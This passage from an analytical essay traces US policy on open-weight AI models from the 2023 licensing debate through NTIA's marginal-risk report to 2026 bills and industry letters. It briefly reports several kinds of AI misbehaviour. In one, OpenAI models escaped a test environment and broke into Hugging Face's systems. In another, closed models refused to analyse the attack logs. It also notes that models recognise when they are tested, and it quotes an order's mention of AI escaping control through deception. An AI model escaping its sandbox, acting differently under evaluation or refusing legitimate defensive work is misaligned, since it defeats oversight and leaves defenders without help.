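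Responsibility for AI was also split among several committees. On the morning of Altman's testimony, the Senate Homeland Security Committee held its own AI hearing, and Senator Alex Padilla had to go back and forth between the two. The House Science Committee and the Senate Intelligence Committee took up the subject within months. Schumer's forums then gathered the best-known witnesses outside the committee system and ended with a list of suggestions for the committees. Blumenthal and Hawley controlled one subcommittee and could not have gotten a new federal agency through Congress by themselves.

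Several people doubted the licensing plan for reasons unrelated to open source. Hirono told the witnesses that she couldn't imagine a scheme that would cover such a vast technology, and that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Blumenthal himself warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists. Anna Lenhart, a policy researcher who welcomed the framework, told WIRED that she did not see how one body could have all the expertise needed for self-driving cars, health care and housing. Jason Matheny of RAND, who did not oppose strict rules, suggested that the government could require safety testing without a licensing agency by making it a condition of its contracts with cloud computing companies, which would then have to impose it on their customers.

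IBM's position is harder to classify. IBM's Christina Montgomery told Senator Lindsey Graham that the country did not need a new AI agency, since existing regulators covered many of the problems. When Graham asked if these tools should need a licence, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". IBM resisted in May because it had long preferred to regulate uses of AI, but by the end of the year it had also joined the open-source campaign.

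Licensing had supporters in both parties. Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, Welch thought an agency was essential, and Marcus proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs. This support suggests that the plan had better prospects than an average bill and was not certain to fail.

### How much the campaign could have mattered

The counterfactual formula turns these judgements into a rough number. Suppose that a licensing law had a 95 percent chance of failing in that Congress without the campaign and a 98 percent chance with it. These figures are illustrative, but 98 percent is close to the failure rate for all bills. The share of the failure due to the campaign is then:

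1 − 0.95 / 0.98 ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent

On those same figures, the campaign cut the chance of a law from 5 percent to 2 percent, a fall of more than half. In that case it deserves credit as a lobbying effort, but very little for the fact that Congress passed no law, since that outcome was already 95 percent likely without it.

The campaign's share depends mostly on how likely a law was without it. A reader impressed by the support from Graham, Hawley and OpenAI might put the chance of failure without the campaign at 80 percent, which raises the campaign's share to about 18 percent. The rate at which bills are enacted is an imperfect guide to these odds, because it includes thousands of bills whose sponsors never expected them to pass and misses proposals that Congress folds into larger bills, as it often does with the annual defence bill. The campaign's share exceeds one half only if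 a licensing law was more likely than not to pass without it, and very little in the history of American technology law supports that.

Defenders of the campaign's importance can reasonably reply that it worked at an earlier stage. Legislators seldom draft a bill that they expect powerful companies to fight, so a campaign can succeed by changing which bills get written. Blumenthal expected to have a proposal by the end of 2023 but did not produce one. The campaign might have made a large difference to whether a licensing bill was written that year. To use illustrative figures again, if the chance of no bill was 60 percent without the campaign and 80 percent with it, the share attributable to the campaign is 25 percent.

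The timing fits this account. Andreessen and Casado addressed the forums in the months when Blumenthal's staff would have been drafting, and the plans of 2024 treated open models far more generously than the framework had. But Altman had proposed lighter rules for less capable open models before most of the campaign began, and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Romney's plan was already in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. After a full year of campaigning, Romney's group also wrote a bill that included a power to block releases, so the campaign had not stopped legislators from taking up the subject. The hearing records contain no draft that Blumenthal's office abandoned or narrowed after hearing from open developers, which would be the strongest support for this account.

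On this evidence, the campaign probably had a small effect on whether Congress passed a licensing law and may have had a moderate effect on how later proposals treated open models.

### Licensing returns in 2025 and 2026

Licensing remained an open question after it failed in 2023, but by May 2025 it had lost its most prominent corporate advocate. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman, appearing before the Senate for the first time in two years, stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down. OpenAI has since moved closer to the open-source side. According to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), which is very critical of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter in July 2026 against limits on open-weight models, while Anthropic did not.

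In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. It would require developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, but not to win approval. Those who refuse would be fined at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Compared with the senators' 2023 framework, the bill covers far fewer models and has no licensing body.

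In 2026 legislators returned to stronger powers. A House bill unveiled in July, after a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model, would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). An order to shut down or restrict a model cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the same concern about open models leads towards a check before release.

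Senate negotiators were discussing such a check by September. The majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Drawing on Reuters reporting, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws, and the senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. They had published no text by 14 September. Cruz had cancelled a committee session before the August recess and said he might hold another.

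These talks have much better prospects than the 2023 framework had, because they involve the leader who controls the Senate's schedule and the chairman of the committee that would handle the bill. They also concern only the most capable models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models, and all three keep their leading models closed. A law limited to those models would not affect most open developers until one of them built a comparable model. Altman suggested something similar in 2023.

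The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which some reporters call the Ban Superintelligence Act, would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, with support from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would ban AI that far exceeds human abilities and require a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence for work on "advanced" AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary could define "advanced" and change the definition as the technology develops. Developers would have to give the secretary full access to their data centres and other infrastructure, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. This is the strictest form of frontier licensing because the permit covers development as well as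 release. It would also let an official lower the threshold, which small open developers feared in 2023.

The bill has not become law, though Wilkins describes it as gaining support. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but it isn't clear that moderate Democrats will back the bill. Casar told reporters that month that a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Sanders repeated the call for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

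Any law that requires permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that make people get official approval before they speak. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's licensing rules for publishing it were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, while no person can read the weights that a training run produces.

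Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court to justify a ban. The Senate negotiators' draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, but it may leave the company to start the case, which would be weaker protection than film distributors got.

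The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

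## The 2023 executive order and its study of open weights

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which did part of what Congress had not done through legislation. It required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and gave the Commerce Department nine months to study open model weights. It did not require licences or stop anyone from publishing weights. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders with a signature, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

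### Reports on the largest models

The reporting duty and the study both concern what the order calls dual-use foundation models. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), work across many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, which matters most for open models.

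Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing these models, or planning to, had to tell Commerce how they secured the training process, who held the finished weights, how they protected those weights and how the models had performed in red-team tests. The first reports had to include any tests of whether a model could help people get biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself.

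The order used training compute as a stand-in for danger until Commerce wrote something better. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in:

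10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Real training runs take longer because chips never work at their full theoretical speed.

Open developers had nothing to report at first, because every open model was well below the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani pointed this out in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, the day after Biden signed the order. They judged it good news on balance and were relieved that it contained no licensing or liability rules. But the order did not exempt open models, so Meta would have to file the same reports as OpenAI once it trained a large enough model. They thought the government's register of large models might lead to licensing. They also noted that fine-tuning can greatly change an open model's behaviour while using too little compute to trigger a report. Their main complaint was that the order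 did not require transparency about training data or how people use the models.

The order's clause on open weights acknowledges "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" and gives the removal of safeguards as an example of the risks. The Commerce Department had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the dangers of fine-tuning, the benefits to research (including safety research) and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

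### What the dates rule out

Andreessen Horowitz's open letter to Biden came too late to have produced that clause. *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, written in the week of the order by the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky for Hardcore Software, links to the letter and treats it as part of the reaction. McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, described the letter on 3 November, four days after Biden signed the order. Mozilla's joint statement of 31 October also came too late, a day after the order. The letter's signers included Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the firm's founders. They repeated the claim from Marc Andreessen's Senate statement that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which Carmack and the firm's Martin Casado later admitted was false.

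Earlier lobbying could still have had an effect. Clement Delangue testified in June, LeCun testified in September, and Andreessen gave his statement to the Senate forum in October. All three addressed Congress, and as far as the public record shows, none of them proposed a Commerce Department study. Their arguments came before the clause, so they pass the hoop test, which shows only that influence was possible.

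The other side had also made its case in time. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out the risks of publishing the most capable models, and Narayanan and colleagues were already citing it on 31 October. The earlier proposal that most specifically matched the order also came from this side. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in July, and the order used the same figure. Officials may have reached it independently, since it is a round number. They also required only reporting above the threshold, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had wanted licensing.

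Sinofsky blamed the order on "incumbent technology leaders" and their lobbyists, but offered no evidence. He was right that executive orders leave little public record of how they were drafted. The White House does not publish drafts or hold hearings on them, so outsiders cannot check whether an early version restricted open weights and a later one did not.

The closest evidence of this kind concerns a different policy. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process March 25 2024* (2024) cites an October 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, in which Karen Hao reported that Commerce was considering a blockade on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs. It also quotes Alan Estevez, the under secretary for export controls, who said in December that his team was "working on what's the answer" for large language models. Officials in the department that would run the study were considering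 restrictions both before and after the order. Perhaps the study was a way to postpone a decision on which they disagreed. That would explain the clause even if the campaign had no influence. So would a habit of commissioning studies, since Biden commissioned several others in the same order, including one by the National Academies on AI and biological risk.

The campaign may have made officials more aware of the benefits of open models, which the clause mentions before the risks. There is no good evidence that the campaign got a planned restriction removed.

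### The request for comments

Biden's choice of agency may have mattered more than the wording of the clause. He gave the study to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises presidents on telecommunications and the internet, rather than to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Both are part of the Commerce Department. NTIA staff later described their conclusions as following long-standing government policies of widespread access to digital technology, a tradition that BIS doesn't share.

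By then the campaign had become better organised in Washington. Axios reported that Ben Horowitz met lawmakers and White House officials there at the end of January 2024, and the Canadian AI company Cohere had just hired its first head of government relations. NTIA published its request for comments in the Federal Register on 26 February. Horowitz's meetings are only weak evidence that the campaign influenced the consultation, since Biden had ordered it three months before they took place.

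NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reports that the agency received 332 comments and held two public events with policy and technology experts. Non-profits and academics also sent a joint letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on 25 March. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology drafted it, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*. Unlike the letter from Andreessen Horowitz, it arrived while officials were still gathering evidence for the report.

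Dean Ball, a policy writer who had submitted a comment favouring open models, roughly estimated how many of the 332 comments took the same position. In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, he describes loading all of them, more than half a million words, into Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in a single prompt and giving them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in batches. Both models estimated that about 80 percent of the comments broadly favoured open models. Ball's own impression was closer to 70 percent.

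The exercise took Ball about an hour, and he said he had not checked the models' estimates by hand. He published no definition of "broadly in favour" and no list of how each comment was classified, so nobody can repeat the count. Some comments were ambiguous. Many supporters wanted "appropriate safeguards", and many thought the most capable models should stay closed at first and become open later. Neither position opposes all restrictions. The agreement between two language models is weak confirmation, because both may make the same mistake with such comments. People who comment on a federal notice are also not a representative sample of the public.

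Ball's account of who took each side is more useful than the percentage. Almost all the organisations that wanted to ban or severely restrict open models were AI safety non-profits. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the left-leaning Center for American Progress all supported open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions on open models, although the campaign suspected them of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. NTIA would have had to overrule nearly every organised interest except the safety groups to recommend a ban.

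### Marginal risk

The campaign's most successful idea in this process was marginal risk, the extra risk from releasing a model's weights. In symbols it is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are released − expected harm if they are not

A study showing that an open model can describe a dangerous virus does not show how much risk the model adds beyond existing sources. If a library has the same description, the added risk may be close to zero.

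The idea of comparing a new threat with existing ones comes from computer security. Researchers at Stanford applied it to open models in a policy brief of December 2023, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises as asking for comparison with closed models or existing technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned it into a method with six steps on 27 February, the day after NTIA's request appeared. They worked through the example of using a model to find flaws in software automatically:

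1. **Threat:** individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to find flaws and then attack through them.
2. **Existing risk:** attackers already had fuzzers, which feed odd inputs to a program until it fails, and free toolkits such as Metasploit.
3. **Existing defences:** software makers can run the same tools first, build security in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Evidence of extra risk:** they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. Nor would keeping models closed reliably prevent misuse, because a developer can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same thing.
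5. **Ease of defence:** defenders can use models too, and they usually have better access to the systems they protect.
6. **Uncertainty:** all this assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models do not tip the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 was low, but the assumptions in the sixth step have since become less certain. By June 2026 the Trump administration was worried enough about what new models could do in cyberattacks to ask for access to them before release.

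The same method led to the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already used open image models to make large numbers of these images. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and defences were poor. Kapoor and colleagues called this marginal risk considerable. But many of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which put them outside the order's definition of dual-use foundation models. A ban on publishing the weights of models that met the definition would have missed many of the open models with the best-documented harms.

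On biological weapons, they noted two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve on the internet as a source of information for an attack. They added that information may not be the main obstacle, since someone still has to make the pathogen. They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They said this did not make the six studies wrong, but that none was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the danger.

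The method has gaps, some of which its creators listed. It does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Its creators also set aside scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, although that is one of the three dangers in the order's definition.

### How closely NTIA followed the campaign

NTIA made marginal risk the basis of its analysis and reported that commenters "generally agreed" with that choice. Some passages are close to those in the academic paper:

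| Point | Kapoor and colleagues, February 2024 | NTIA, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for risk | Closed models or existing technology "such as web search" | Closed models or other technology, including search engines |
| Effect of release | Developers cannot withdraw access or monitor and moderate use | Developers "cannot rescind access to the weights or perform moderation" |
| State of the evidence | "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" | "not sufficient to definitively determine" whether restrictions are warranted |
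| Next step | More research on actual risks | Monitoring by government, with restrictions possible later |

The paper came out five months before the report, so the overlap is evidence of influence. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative, along with Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science office for part of 2022. It was therefore a product of the campaign's network as well as an academic paper. NTIA also wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on public feedback. The report's text supports that claim, though agencies have reasons to make it whether or not it is true.

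The two documents still differ in important ways. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater for dual-use foundation models than for search engines, smaller models or other technology. It also had to come from future models and add to the risk from those already public. NTIA included the last condition because restricting weights that people have already downloaded does little.

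The estimated risk of releasing an open model depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose criminals could carry out 10 attacks of some kind a year with web search alone, 12 with the closed and open models already available, and 13 if a new open model came out. Compared with web search alone, all the models together, including the new one, add 3 attacks a year. Compared with what is already available, the new model adds 1. The smaller number is the right one for deciding whether to block that release. But if ten developers in turn each release a model that adds one attack a year, no single release looks alarming, even though together they add ten. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

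### The case that evidence comes too late

Both sides accept that nobody can recall published weights. People who wanted restrictions therefore answered the demand for evidence by arguing that if a government waits until researchers have proved that an open model is dangerous, criminals will already have it. Seger and colleagues asked for licences, audits and liability for this reason, and in some cases for developers not to release a model at all, according to Narayanan and colleagues.

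NTIA conceded most of this. Researchers study open models mainly after release, so their results give a baseline for comparison but are weak evidence about models that do not exist yet. The agency wrote that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after" the models are public. On biological weapons, it said that no existing model, open or closed, helped more than the internet did, but that models with specialised training data or better reasoning over many steps might.

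Its answer was to watch closed models for early warning. In 2024 the best closed models were ahead of the open ones, and Ball put the lag at 12 to 18 months. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, officials have until an open model catches up to do something about it. The plan works only if:

time to detect the danger + time to act < lag between closed and open models

Judging by Commerce's record, the timing would have been tight. Biden ordered reports on large models in October 2023, but BIS did not propose a permanent rule to collect them until September 2024, more than ten months later, and had not completed it by mid-November. At that speed, a restriction might have arrived just as an open model did. The plan also fails if an open developer reaches a dangerous ability first, or if open developers close the gap.

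Supporters of open models could answer that acting early has drawbacks too. Banning a model that turns out to be harmless deprives researchers of it, and NTIA credited open models with helping people to study AI safety, build cyber defences and process private data without sending it to an AI company. Neither acting early nor waiting is a neutral default. How many needless bans a person will accept to avoid one mistake depends on whether they think the worst case is a pandemic or a somewhat better phishing email.

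### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* describes three options. The government could restrict the availability of weights for dual-use foundation models, keep evaluating the risks and build the capacity to respond, or simply accept or promote openness. NTIA chose the second. It advised against restrictions "at this time" because there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify them. It did not choose openness alone because it also could not show that restrictions would never be needed. Monitoring would give officials better evidence and more expertise, and would still let them ban certain kinds of model later.

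The work would have had three stages. Officials would first collect evidence by supporting research, encouraging standards and, "if appropriate", compelling developers to accept audits and disclose information. These duties could cover closed models as well as open ones. They would then measure the lag between closed and open models and decide which test results should cause concern. Finally, if those results appeared, officials could restrict access to a model or use a milder remedy.

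Some members of the campaign got more of what they had asked for than others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had wanted compulsory transparency reports, so they could welcome the idea of compulsory disclosure. Mozilla got the caution it had requested. Andrew Ng got less of what he wanted, because he objected to reporting requirements for the developers of foundation models. None of them got a promise that open models would stay legal.

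How much of this would have happened anyway? Several things pointed towards monitoring even without the campaign. There was little evidence of extra harm within the order's definition, no leading AI company was asking for a ban, and NTIA's tradition favoured openness. To use illustrative figures, if NTIA had an 80 percent chance of advising against restrictions without the campaign and a 90 percent chance with it, the share due to the campaign is:

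1 − 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percent

The campaign probably deserves a much larger share of the credit for the report's reasoning. Another agency could easily have asked how dangerous open models are without subtracting the danger that already existed. The campaign's academics supplied the definition, the list of comparisons and the vocabulary when NTIA needed them. This influence over how officials think about a problem may last longer than a recommendation.

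### The duty the campaign did not remove

NTIA's study did not change the reporting duty, which came from a different part of the order. Horowitz had told Axios that a FLOP threshold was too hard to enforce, but Commerce went ahead with the reporting requirement. It sent major AI developers and cloud companies a mandatory survey and collected the first answers before proposing a permanent rule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

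The proposal came on 11 September 2024. According to AGORA's summary, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it would have required companies to notify the government every quarter if they were training models or acquiring computing clusters above the thresholds. Companies already covered would also have had to confirm when they had nothing to report. BIS argued that the information was vital for checking that advanced systems could withstand cyberattacks and that foreign adversaries had limited opportunity to misuse them.

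In the autumn of 2024, a year after the order, the campaign had a favourable report on open weights but had failed to stop the rule based on compute. A developer would have been free to publish an open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP after telling the government about it.

### After January 2025

After his election, Trump revoked the order and with it the instruction to Commerce behind both the survey and the proposed rule, which BIS had not finalized. The reporting duty, which the campaign had failed to remove by argument, thus ended with a change of president. Some of the campaign's investors supported Trump's election, but the revocation covered the whole order, most of which had nothing to do with open models.

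NTIA's monitoring plan had even less protection, because it was advice to a president who left office six months later and no law required anyone to carry it out. The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, which was closer to the option NTIA had rejected as premature.

Some of the monitoring returned in another form on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before they go to outside partners. Agencies are to choose these models using classified tests of their cyberattack capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a clause stating that the order authorises no "mandatory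 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". An executive order now contains the campaign's central 2023 demand on licensing, though another president could revoke it too.

In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the administration had exempted American open-weight models from even the voluntary review and had no plans to publish the review's rules. If NTIA was right that closed models give early warning of what open ones will soon do, officials still learn something from testing only closed models. But they leave untested the releases that nobody can reverse. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. That remedy does not work on published weights.

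The evidence NTIA wanted has been slow to arrive. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still recommends comparing each open release with closed models and existing tools, but finds that most evaluations do not do so systematically. It also describes two problems that got less attention in 2024. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes pre-release results less reliable. A model's risk can also grow after release as others fine-tune it, so the framework recommends further tests at set points after release. For models that surpass the best closed ones, it recommends the most intensive pre-release testing, along with outside audits.

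Business groups are again defending open weights. The Business Software Alliance has asked lawmakers to protect access to them, citing lower costs for companies across the economy (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December 2026).

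## Competition with China as a cause of US support for open models

The US government considered restricting open models in 2023 and was promoting them by July 2025. The 2023 campaign and competition with China are both possible causes of the change. Chinese companies began publishing open-weight models nearly as good as the best American ones, which gave US officials a reason to want strong American models that anyone could download. Officials made some of their decisions before Chinese open models worried them, which helps to separate the two explanations.

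### China in the arguments of 2023

In 2023 American politicians mostly cited China as a reason to restrict open models. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted export controls to keep advanced models away from China, and Mark Warner warned that published weights help foreign governments. Competition with China can also be a reason to support open models, because developers around the world may build on Chinese models if American companies publish none.

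Some campaigners were already making similar arguments. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and said open-source AI should spread freely. Delangue told Congress the same month that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American interests. Non-profit campaigners relied on other arguments. Mozilla's joint statement is about research, accountability and competition, and does not mention China.

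The China argument was also still a prediction at the time. Developers of open models, including those in China, commonly started from Meta's Llama models, and few American companies depended on a Chinese model.

### The export rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that set up a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled exports of model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but not published weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, this exclusion left most open-source development outside the system. Commerce also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since restricting it would achieve little when a better model was free to download. As open models improved, the controls would therefore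 have covered fewer closed ones.

R1, the Chinese open-weight model that alarmed Washington, cannot have caused the exemption, because DeepSeek released it on 20 January, a week after the rule. Officials had written the rule largely to keep computing power and advanced models from China, so rivalry was pushing them towards control, but they still exempted open weights. In late 2023 the Commerce Department had been considering restrictions on a broad category of AI programs. NTIA then collected its 332 comments and advised against restrictions. Commerce's stated reason for the exemption, that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks", is close to NTIA's.

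The exemption for open weights is some of the better evidence for the campaign's influence, but there are two other explanations for it. American export law has long excluded published information, so officials would have had to depart from their own rules to control open weights. The exemption also made little practical difference at the time, because Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold for controls.

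The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. That ended the planned control on closed weights, so open weights no longer needed an exemption.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests, and its licence let anyone use and modify it. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call".

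Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, write that lawmakers then "quickly realized" that American open developers had to be able to compete globally. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, which wants federal support for such developers, so they have a motive to stress the Chinese threat, but they also have one to credit lobbying. They attribute the change of mood in 2024 to the comments sent to NTIA and the later urgency to DeepSeek, which fits the dates.

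Chinese models kept spreading. Alibaba's Qwen family passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026, according to Ramaswamy and Perault. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-Source AI Debate* reports that people have built more than 113,000 models from Qwen, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. A study by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, found that Chinese open models had as much as 30 percent of usage on the service in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers are unlikely to represent everyone who uses AI.

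The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The section gives three practical reasons for open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send to an AI company, and academics need weights for rigorous experiments. It adds that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", and that America needs leading ones "founded on American values". The plan describes the decision to publish a model as "fundamentally up to the developer".

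The plan's recommendations are modest. The government should make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to buy, expand a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data, and publish a new research strategy. NTIA, which had advised the president a year earlier to monitor open models, should help small businesses adopt them. The plan does not exempt open models from future laws.

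The plan's practical reasons for supporting open models had already been given in 2023 and in NTIA's report. Some of the people who worked on the plan had also been involved in the debate. Dean Ball, its main staff drafter, had counted the comments to NTIA, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser who worked on it, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. This is stronger evidence of the campaign's influence than a meeting with officials, because people from the debate were writing the policy. But they had those jobs because Trump won the election, and Ball had been active in the debate mainly since 2024.

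In July 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order. In March 2024 J.D. Vance, then a senator, had called open source the solution to left-wing bias in AI models, a motive unrelated to China. A Trump administration would probably have left open models alone even without DeepSeek. DeepSeek better explains why it went further and promoted them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said "we have to win in open source too".

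### The accusations of copying

In 2026 the popularity of Chinese models also became an argument for restrictions. American officials accused Chinese companies of improving their models by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A developer can send a closed model thousands of questions through ordinary accounts and train on the answers without seeing its weights.

On 23 April the White House science office described Chinese distillation as deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, then opened an inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models. They wrote first to Airbnb, which had publicly called the Chinese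 model Qwen "fast and cheap", and to Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor reportedly ran on a model built from a Moonshot model, also Chinese.

It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The chairs later concluded that "much" of it rested on capabilities taken from American models. But DeepSeek has also published original technical research, so distillation is unlikely to explain all of it. If distillation is the main cause, the capabilities are coming from closed American models, and stopping American companies from publishing weights would do little to slow that progress.

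### The July 2026 letter

Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3, intensified the dispute in July. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others asked policymakers in a public letter to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter came four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

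The letter is titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" and warns that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", though it does not mention China. Much of the rest resembles the arguments made in 2023. The signers argue that open weights increase competition and let outside researchers find flaws, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a standard similar to the marginal-risk test. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

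The signers' defence of distillation is newer. They call it a common technique and ask lawmakers to target unlawful copying without restricting the method. American open developers use distillation too, so a broad ban aimed at Moonshot could hurt them. The signers also give more weight to cyber defence, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

That month, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. This supports the signers' point about defenders. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries about the open release of models capable of such a break-in.

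### Did OpenAI sign?

OpenAI was not among the letter's first signatories but signed later. Nvidia's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, not including OpenAI or Google. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* was therefore right about the list its reporter saw. By 25 July, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI, and Axios reported that Google joined that weekend. Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

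The later list shows how far the companies had moved since 2023:

| Organisation | Position in 2023 | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, IBM | Launched the AI Alliance | Signed at once |
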